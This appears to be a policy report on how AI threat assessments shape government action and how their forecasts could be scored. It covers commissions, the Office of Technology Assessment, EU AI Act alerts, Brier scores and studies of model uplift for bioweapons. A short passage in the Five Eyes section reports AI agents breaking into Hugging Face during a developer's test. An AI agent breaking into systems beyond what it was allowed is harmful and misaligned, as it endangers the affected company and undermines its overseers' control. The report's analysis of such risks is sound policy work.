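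Tama's account of the Robb-Silberman Commission is a good model of how to trace influence on policy. President George W. Bush appointed the commission in 2004, after inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, mainly to relieve political pressure. It proposed merging the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work into one security service and creating a national security division in the Justice Department. The White House had not been considering changes on that scale, and the FBI's director opposed the new security service. Bush ordered both changes. A Justice Department official told Tama that "they wouldn't have happened but for the commission", and a senior FBI official agreed, although the bureau had resisted. The timing, the match between the proposals and Bush's orders, and the testimony from an agency that had resisted all suggest that the commission caused the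 changes.

The ratings are less convincing than the case studies. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, pointed out that between two and 20 people rated each commission, with a median of six. A terrorism commission led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored 2.78, which Johnson thought too low given the quiet changes it had led to inside the agencies. He had worked for that commission, so he had a stake in its reputation, as did many of the people Tama interviewed.

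Tama also counts any reform that officials adopt as a success, even if they carry it out badly or it turns out to be a mistake. Amy Zegart, who counted only recommendations that were carried out, found that intelligence commissions achieved very little in the 1990s. Tama replied that their findings differed partly because her standard was stricter and partly because she chose a decade without a major crisis.

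A proposal that policymakers ignore may still be useful after a crisis. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on American soil within 25 years and proposed a homeland security agency. Newspapers and the new administration mostly ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's chairmen to testify and based a bill on their proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security followed in 2002. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011), a congressional aide says that the department would not exist without the commission. Podcaster Rob Wiblin expects another shocking incident to make politicians far more willing to act on AI, and wants people to draft good legislation before it happens.

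These findings suggest that the science advisers' study for the Super Intelligence Force has some advantages, because the executive branch ordered it after the agent attacks of 2026 and limited it to three areas. But Tama excluded panels set up by standing bodies, and the commissions he studied gained their influence mostly from political credibility, which a study under David Sacks may lack among Democrats. His finding that expertise matters less also may not fully apply to AI. A respected former senator can judge whether two agencies should merge, but judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires technical expertise.

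### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence bill that President Trump signed in August 2018. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018) describes its mandate as a sweeping review of AI in national security, with findings and recommendations due within six months. The commission continued until October 2021. It had all the features that Tama associates with little influence: a broad mandate, creation by Congress and no crisis that prompted it.

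NSCAI nevertheless got many of its ideas into law, probably because it did much of Congress's drafting. Its staff, under executive director Yll Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and White House official, sent recommendations in batches while committees were still writing the annual defence bill. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) included a funding table and an appendix of legislative language. A committee aide who liked a proposal could copy the text instead of spending weeks writing it. The commissioners also agreed among themselves, and Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations* reported a unanimous vote for another 35 recommendations.

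The commission was right to target the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year and a president finds hard to veto. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through that bill. Trump vetoed the bill for fiscal year 2021, which contained several of the commission's proposals, but Congress overrode him. After delivering its final report in March 2021, the commission planned to spend its last six months working on the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

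The fiscal 2021 act shows how much the wording of a provision matters. The commission wanted a senior steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by the deputy defence secretary, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior intelligence official. Congress took up the idea but wrote that the defence secretary "may" set up a steering committee, which left the Pentagon free to do nothing.

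The other provision set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers computing power and data they couldn't otherwise afford. The commission had recommended such a resource in March 2020, and legislators introduced a bill for the task force that June. This timing is consistent with the commission having influenced Congress, but Stanford University, with support from other universities, had been campaigning for a similar "national research cloud", so Congress might have acted anyway. The commission probably made the bill more likely to pass, but nobody can say by how much.

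Some claims about the commission's success are wrong. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, a newsletter item that summarises a Wired article, credits the commission with recommendations in more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. Congress passed fewer than 100 laws in total that year. The figure may be a garbled count of individual recommendations or provisions.

The commission's membership drew more serious complaints. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies sell cloud computing to the government, and the commission recommended that the government buy and fund much more AI. In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. Members had to disclose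 their interests to the government but not to the public.

People with no connection to the industry could hardly have given Congress the same knowledge of it. But an executive who stands to gain from a larger AI budget is a poor choice to vote on one, even if the budget is sensible. Members with such a stake could have published it, stayed out of votes on purchasing, and still explained the technology to the others.

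The commission also tried to work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it for its records in 2019. A federal judge ruled that December that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, and in June 2020 that it must also obey the Federal Advisory Committee Act and open its meetings. By then it had worked in private for more than a year. Congress passed the fiscal 2021 act and the commission published its final report after the June ruling, so openness did not stop the commission from getting its proposals adopted. This is only one case, but it weakens the argument that such a body needs secrecy to be useful.

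After the commission closed, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Bajraktari became its head. Tama found that this kind of follow-up helps, because someone needs to promote a commission's ideas after it disbands. The project also gave Schmidt, a wealthy investor, a continuing role in work that had begun under public authority.

### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

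Another congressional body has made a much larger request with much less preparation. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 as a permanent body to report on how trade with China affects national security. Party leaders in Congress appoint its 12 members. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Leland Miller says that many people in Washington work on today's problems, while the commission tries to identify more distant ones.

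The top recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for government orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

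The commission held six public hearings that year, one of them on emerging technologies, and heard 59 expert witnesses. All 12 members approved the report. It runs to almost 800 pages but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that make the recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told reporters at the time that China was racing to build AGI, though the report contains no public evidence of this. The report defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so a reader can't tell whether a system that only matched people would count.

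The commission puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, so secret evidence may exist. But Michael Kuiken, the commission member who proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave a different reason when he told Axios (2025) that they should assume China could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. That may be a good reason for taking precautions against a surprise, but it is a weak basis for a race because it would justify the same programme whatever the agencies found. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the United States had the capability than China.

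The recommendation got attention immediately. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, described every AI policy researcher's phone lighting up at once. Two years later, Congress had not created the programme. Several things that followed resemble it, and the tracing method helps to judge them:

| What followed | Resemblance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, announced in January 2025 | A huge programme to build AI data centres, launched at the White House | OpenAI and its partners planned it as a private investment |
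| The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 | The order compares its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project | It uses AI, federal data and national laboratories to speed up science, and does not set out to build AGI |
| The AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress required in December 2025 | It must study advanced AI and what rival states are doing | It studies and plans; it does not fund a race |

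The steering committee is the closest match in law. The defence bill for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set it up by April 2026 and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee would also consider how people could override AI systems and how commanders would keep control, subjects that the race proposal left out. Nothing in the public record links the committee to the USCC. The commission may have made AGI a more respectable topic in Congress, but so did the models' progress and the companies' own predictions.

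Later recommendations are harder to track. The commission's 2025 report put a priority recommendation on advanced technologies, including AI, in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so outsiders can't compare it with any law. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers topics including what it calls the AI tech stack, and Radio Free Asia counted 30 recommendations in it. That report appeared on 18 November, so it is too early to look for results.

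If Congress had adopted the Manhattan Project proposal, the commission would have scored very well on Tama's measure, even though the evidence would have been just as thin. A sponsor should therefore judge an assessment's influence and quality separately, and worry most about a report that is influential but poor.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because legislators felt they depended too much on the executive branch for technical advice. The office, which lasted more than two decades, was designed to inform Congress without telling it what to do. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw OTA and approved its studies, most of which congressional committees had requested. The staff did the research with help from outside advisers who often disagreed with each other. By 1995 OTA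 had published about 750 reports.

Some of these were threat assessments. In a 1993 study of weapons of mass destruction, OTA estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending largely on the weather. The range gave legislators a better idea of the uncertainty than a single figure would have.

OTA usually listed policy options and the likely effects of each, without recommending one. Republicans and Democrats could use the same study to argue for different choices, which helped the office keep the support of a board with equal numbers from both parties. An AI study in this style might compare voluntary testing, compulsory testing and licences, and estimate how much each would cost and what it would miss.

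The drawback was that OTA could seldom claim credit for a law. In 1983 it reported that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Supporters of the ban used OTA's findings, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for it too. OTA had improved many debates, but without famous laws to its credit, it was harder to defend when legislators later looked for savings.

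Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own budget. In 1995 the House voted for a proposal by Amo Houghton, a Republican, to save much of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, but the Senate refused. The office, which cost about $22 million a year, closed that September. Historians and former staff still disagree about why it closed.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem |
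|---|---|---|
| Congress wanted a symbolic saving | The new majority had promised to cut its own staff and agencies, and few voters would miss OTA | Congress's audit and research offices survived with smaller budgets |
| Republicans thought it was biased | Its studies in the 1980s had doubted that President Reagan's missile defence plan could work | The best-known quarrel was a decade old, and some Republicans defended the office |
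| It was too slow | Major studies often took more than a year, so some missed the debate | It had been slow for years without losing its funding |
| It had too few friends | It worked mainly for committee leaders, so many new members had never used it | This explains why the defence was weak better than why the attack began |
| The new leaders preferred other advice | Speaker Newt Gingrich wanted members to talk to scientists directly | The effect is hard to separate from the wish to save money |

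In 1984 OTA published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, which concluded that a near-perfect missile defence was too unlikely to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and it refused. This dispute was probably not the main cause of OTA's closure, because Republicans controlled the Senate until January 1987 and did not seriously attack the office's budget in that time. It may, however, have left resentment that mattered later.

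The most likely explanation is the first and fourth combined. The promise to cut spending put every small office at risk, and OTA had few defenders among the members who arrived in 1995. Its balanced board protected it from capture by one party but did not make it useful to people outside the board and the committees. An AI assessment office could reduce this risk by answering short questions from any member within days, alongside its long studies. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so proposals to revive it often amount to restoring its funding.

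### Triggers that require an answer

A law can require officials to respond to an assessment, even if it can't make them agree with it. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will carry it out and giving reasons if it won't. The board investigates crashes and can't issue rules, so this duty gives it much of its power. A minister who rejects advice in writing will have to explain that decision if the same accident happens again.

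The science advisers' study of AI carries a weaker requirement for the government to respond. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year of a presidential committee's public report what he proposes to do about it, or why he will do nothing. If the advisers report in February 2027, the response would be due by February 2028, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. The requirement applies only to public reports, which gives an administration a reason to keep an awkward one private, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to respond.

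The European Union has a trigger made for AI. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and the Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests and take no instructions from anyone. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model, in either of two situations:

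- The panel has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union.
- It has reason to suspect that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, for example because it is as capable as the most advanced models.

The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. The Commission can then investigate the model, require the developer to reduce the risk and classify the model as one with systemic risk. If the panel lacks information it needs, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer, so the experts do not have to rely entirely on published research.

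The word "trigger" slightly overstates an alert's effect. The Act says that the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one, but does not require it to. If the office takes measures, it must inform a board of member states. The American transport secretary can also refuse to act, but must publish the reasons. A similar duty would be a small burden on the Commission and would make it much harder to leave an alert unanswered.

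No qualified alert seems to be on public record so far. That is weak evidence about the models' safety or the experts' courage, because the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, and the Act's article on alerts doesn't require anybody to announce one.

The main benefit of a trigger is that assessors don't need a friend in office or a front-page story to get officials' attention. It also creates a record, so if the panel warned about a model in March and the Commission did nothing until an attack in September, an investigator could see who knew what and when. The assessment's influence would be much easier to trace, because the law would have tied it to a decision in advance.

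But the consequences of an alert put pressure on the people who send it. In the swine flu outbreak of 2009, several European governments had agreed to buy vaccine once the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, so its declaration was worth a great deal of money to drug companies. The outbreak turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO's expert advisers of serving the industry. WHO had kept most of their names secret to protect them from lobbying, which made the accusations harder to answer. A review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing.

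A yes-or-no alarm can also make experts hesitate. In January 2020, WHO's emergency committee split over whether the new coronavirus outbreak was an international emergency and asked for an intermediate level of warning. WHO declared the emergency a week later.

Some arithmetic shows why hesitation is tempting. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The panel should then send an alert whenever it thinks the chance of real danger is above this threshold:

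cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

If the panel alerted the Commission about many models just above the threshold, about nine in ten would turn out to be harmless. The panel would look foolish despite following the right rule. Experts who worry about their reputations, or about angry developers, will therefore wait until they are much more certain, even though the Act requires only "reason to suspect" and so allows a low threshold.

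The Commission chooses the panel's members and receives their alerts, so it could avoid unwelcome work by appointing people who are cautious about sending them. An outside body could nominate some of the members to reduce that risk. The panel could also state a probability with each alert and have a lower level of warning that only requires the AI Office to question the developer. It should publish, after a delay if necessary, how many alerts it considered and how many it sent. Officials who pressured the experts not to send alerts would then have to explain, for example, why the panel considered 12 in a year and sent none.

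## Checking whether past assessments were right

A government that has acted on an assessment should later check whether the judgements were right, but few do this systematically. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that intelligence agencies seldom keep an objective record of their accuracy, partly because analysts rarely state numerical probabilities and nobody routinely tracks what happened afterwards. Without such a record, people judge an agency by its most famous failure, such as the 2002 estimate on Iraq, and can't tell how often its other judgements are right.

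### Why threat assessments are hard to score

When a forecast's wording is vague, two people can read it differently. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported to President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". They meant odds of about 30%, and the general who wrote the report thought readers would take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. The invasion failed, so someone scoring the forecast will consider it reasonable if they read the phrase as 30% and poor if they read it as 70%.

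Scorers sometimes ask readers to guess what probability a report implies, but the readers' own opinions can influence their guesses. *Too soon to tell* describes this problem in a commentary on a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The readers' guesses closely tracked their own opinions, so the study may have scored those opinions instead of the reports.

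A forecast without a deadline can't be shown to be wrong. If an assessor writes that AI agents will one day cripple a hospital network, and a critic calls the claim false after two years without such an incident, the assessor can reply that it hasn't happened yet.

A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Organisations spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs probably prevented many failures, but some countries that had done much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated. A body that assesses AI threats could similarly compare hospitals that installed the recommended defences with hospitals that didn't, as long as criminals attacked enough of both.

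### Calibration and the Brier score

Once forecasts have dates and probabilities, an outsider can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an assessor gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 should happen. A useful assessor also discriminates, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella.

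The Brier score takes account of both qualities. The scorer writes each probability as a number between 0 and 1, and writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The five forecasts below are invented.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
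|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government tester reports that a model has taken over a simulated network with active defenders | 31 March | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Police charge someone with using an AI agent to attack a hospital | 30 June | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A developer confirms that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights | 30 September | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A developer withdraws a model from sale for safety reasons | 31 December | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
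| An AI-enabled attack closes a large hospital group for more than a week | 31 December | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 0.74, so the score is 0.74 ÷ 5 = 0.148. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. About two-thirds of the total comes from the fourth forecast, because squaring makes large errors count much more than small ones. Five forecasts are too few to judge calibration. The probabilities add up to 2.0, so the assessor expected about two of the events to happen. Three did, but the difference could easily be luck.

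An assessor gets the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Suppose they believe an attack has a 10% chance. If they say so, their expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Saying 30% to look vigilant worsens it to 0.13, and saying 0% to look decisive worsens it to 0.10.

Scores are much less helpful for forecasts of rare catastrophes. If a disaster has a 10% chance each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An assessor who said 1% would score better in each of those years than one who said 10%, even if 10% was correct. It is better to score forecasts of events that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as test results, thefts of model weights and failed attacks, because these happen often enough to show who is well calibrated.

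### How accurate were Canada's analysts?

Mandel and Barnes used the Brier score to evaluate forecasts from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, internal versions of reports by the 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa included numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts. Two experts from outside the division later judged whether the predicted events had happened.

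Even these unusually careful analysts made many forecasts that nobody could score. About 16% of their 2,315 unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. About a fifth of the rest were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether the predicted event had happened. After a few other exclusions, Mandel and Barnes were left with 1,514 forecasts, about two-thirds of the total.

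The analysts did very well on those. In 94% of cases they were on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The first number is the score someone would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The second is the improvement the analysts made by distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, and the third is the penalty for imperfect calibration. The analysts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (the second number divided by the first, 0.182 ÷ 0.240). In an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best human forecasters explained about 20%.

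The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Their probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points from perfect calibration, mostly because they were too close to 50%. The analysts were more underconfident on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes cut the gap to about 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had used to devise it, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own errors before copying it.

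Barnes had an interest in a good result because he used to work at the secretariat, as Yirka (2014) noted in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Outside experts judged the outcomes, which reduces this worry. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger study by Mandel and Barnes, collected 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. It again found very good calibration and underconfidence, and it found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results.

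It is less clear that analysts could do as well on AI. The Canadian forecasts mostly concerned the next year in a region that the analysts had studied for a long time, whereas an AI assessor may have to judge a capability that no model had six months earlier. An analyst with a good average may also be badly wrong on the question that matters most. But forecasting skill can be measured. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) reports on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The same people tended to do well throughout, and those who were trained in probability or worked in teams that discussed their reasons tended to do better. A sponsor could use a similar contest to choose some of its assessors.

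### The Gaither report and the missile gap

A mistaken assessment can affect policy for years before anyone corrects it. In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts, first led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, to study shelters against nuclear attack. The committee widened the study to cover the whole nuclear balance and delivered its secret report that November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It warned that Soviet long-range missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground, a threat that "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960". It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for shelters.

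Eisenhower rejected most of the spending, but the main conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks. Official intelligence estimates added to the alarm by projecting that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the country faced a "missile gap". After taking office, he ordered more missile submarines and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, though the true number was probably four.

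The Gaither committee gave a date, but its phrase "may become critical" is too vague to score. The estimate of 500 missiles was more exact, and it was more than a hundred times too high. One cause was that the analysts estimated what Soviet factories could build, while politicians and journalists treated the figure as a forecast of what they would build. Soviet leaders chose to build very few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. The American build-up doesn't explain that choice, so nobody can defend the estimate as a warning that prevented the harm.

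### Do language models help people make biological weapons?

Researchers have studied this question several times since 2023, and their answers depend heavily on what they measured. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three people played attackers, each team planning an attack in one of four scenarios. Four teams could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two language models. Participants worked for up to 80 hours each over seven weeks, and experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Plans from the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. None of the plans reached the level the experts considered satisfactory.

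The exercise had so few teams that it could have missed a real benefit. It tested only planning and used models from the summer of 2023, one of which refused many questions. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that a test of planning could not justify RAND's public conclusion that models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. RAND's full report was more cautious and recommended watching later models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that a congressional commission on biotechnology reached a similar conclusion that month but limited it to "at this time".

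Brent and McKelvey (2025) gave a much more worrying answer in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published on 31 December 2025. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They concluded that models could already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon, and argued that earlier assessors had put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. But conversations with a model can't show whether a novice could carry out its instructions, or would have done just as well with a search engine. They also used different models and a different method from Mouton and colleagues, so their findings don't prove the first study wrong.

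*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading models from mid-2025 with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

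People with models did tend to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also didn't test whether people could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for frontier models, since the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

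*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did even better. An assessor who had seen only this study would probably have expected a larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

By August 2026, RAND researchers had proposed nine ways to reduce a risk they considered potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The models had improved since RAND's first study, so its change of position doesn't show that the study was wrong. The change does show why an assessor should name the models, the users and the stage of the attack in every conclusion. "Models from summer 2023 did not measurably improve attack plans"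 is still a fair summary of the first study, while "AI does not increase the risk" soon became hard to defend.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In a survey accompanying the laboratory trial, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and wrongly expected models to more than double the success rate.

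Forecasters have tended to underestimate what models can do on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel to predict the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results published since the survey closed, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

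The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows the same tendency over a longer period. Its organisers recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. They were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public.

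Forecasts aren't always too low, however. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a similar exercise for 2025 was about right on test scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. People who choose to answer such a survey may follow AI more closely than members of a general panel do.

These results suggest that an assessor should estimate a model's abilities separately from what people will achieve with it. Raising every estimate to correct for past underestimates could make forecasts about people less accurate. However, one trial is too little evidence for a general rule, and the forecasts might have been more accurate if the participants had had more practice using models.

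*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports panel members' predictions of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The evaluator METR measures the length of these tasks by how long they take a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. Anyone can score both forecasts in January, because each has a date, a number and a named source for the answer.

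### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a warning to business leaders. They wrote that frontier models were "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence. They added: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

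The news coverage made this more dramatic. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, wrote for CNN that models capable of attacks that could "overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses" were months away. The word "overwhelm" doesn't appear in the agencies' statement. The Australian agency ASD's own summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), repeats a milder line from the text, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.

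Some events had fitted the warning by early December, less than six months later. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later gave its model Astra the company's first "critical" rating for cyber capability. Both support the agencies' view that AI was changing cyber security quickly. But the agents broke in during a developer's test, whereas the agencies had warned mainly about malicious actors using AI. A break-in at one company also does not show that AI can overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses in general.

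A fair scorer would leave CNN's version open for now, because "months, not years" could reasonably mean any time up to about two years. Nobody can score the agencies' own version, because they didn't say which expectations the models would exceed or by how much. The agencies wanted executives to fix weaknesses faster, and an urgent sentence may do that better than a probability. They could still have put two or three precise forecasts in an appendix, so that executives could later check them and decide how seriously to take the next warning.

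### Does accuracy bring influence?

Famous cases suggest that officials don't reliably favor accurate assessments. The missile gap didn't exist but influenced budgets, and Team B's exaggerations probably influenced policy. Officials mostly ignored the Hart-Rudman Commission's correct warning. But people remember these cases because they are striking, so they may not be typical.

A better test would score many assessments separately for accuracy and influence. Tama rated only the influence of 51 commissions, and Mandel and Barnes measured only the accuracy of Canadian analysts' forecasts, so neither study can show whether accuracy brings influence. The Canadian analysts' numbers didn't appear in the finished reports, so ministers had no easy way to see how accurate the analysts were.

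Officials who can't check technical claims rely partly on an organisation's track record, so there is some reason to expect accurate organisations to gain influence when that record is public. At present, officials have to go by reputation, which may depend more on confidence and good connections than on accuracy.

### A procedure for keeping score

A body that writes AI threat assessments could start keeping score with its next report:

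1. Before publication, rewrite each main judgement as a claim about an event, with a deadline and a source that will settle whether it happened.
2. Give each claim a probability. If it depends on a condition, such as Congress passing a law, state the condition and cancel the forecast if the condition isn't met.
3. Put the claims in a public register on the day the assessment comes out. When the assessors change their minds, they add a new forecast and leave the old one visible.
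4. Ask two outsiders to decide whether each event happened, without showing them the probabilities. A third person settles disagreements.
5. Publish the results every year, including the Brier score, a table of calibration and the number of claims that were too vague to settle.

A register entry based on the Five Eyes warning might look like this, with an invented probability:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
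| Claim | A government body or company with more than 10,000 staff confirms that criminals used an AI agent to break into its network and stop a main service for more than 24 hours |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 40%, stated on 15 December 2026 |
| Evidence that settles it | A public statement by the victim or by a national cyber security agency |
| Defensive action to record | The share of large organisations that install urgent security updates within a week |

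The last line helps scorers handle warnings that prevent harm. If the attack doesn't happen and organisations have become much faster at repairs, they should still count the forecast as usual, but note that the warning may have helped. They can then check whether organisations that stayed slow suffered more attacks.

Some claims will have to stay secret. An agency can give those to its inspector general and publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. When the agency releases the text, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed it. The agency should add random characters to the text before calculating the code, so that outsiders can't work out a short claim by testing guesses against it.

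Assessors could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so the sponsor or an outside panel should set some of the questions. The scorers should compare each assessor's score with that of a simple rule applied to the same questions, such as assuming that last year's rate of attacks will continue. An assessor who can't beat the rule adds little, even with a high score.

Judging calibration takes many forecasts. If an assessor correctly gives 20 independent events a 70% chance, anywhere from 10 to 18 could happen through ordinary luck. With 200 events, the range narrows to roughly 127 to 153. A body that registers 40 claims a year, spread over several levels of probability, would need years to learn much about its calibration at any one level. Several bodies could learn faster by answering some of the same questions, because scorers could then compare their forecasts for each event.

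## Comparing the designs that have been proposed

Few of the people who have designed assessment bodies for AI have planned how to keep score. Most set out to fix something else, such as small budgets, missing evidence or testers who depend on developers. Six questions make their designs comparable:

1. Who gives the body its mandate?
2. Who pays for it?
3. What can it see?
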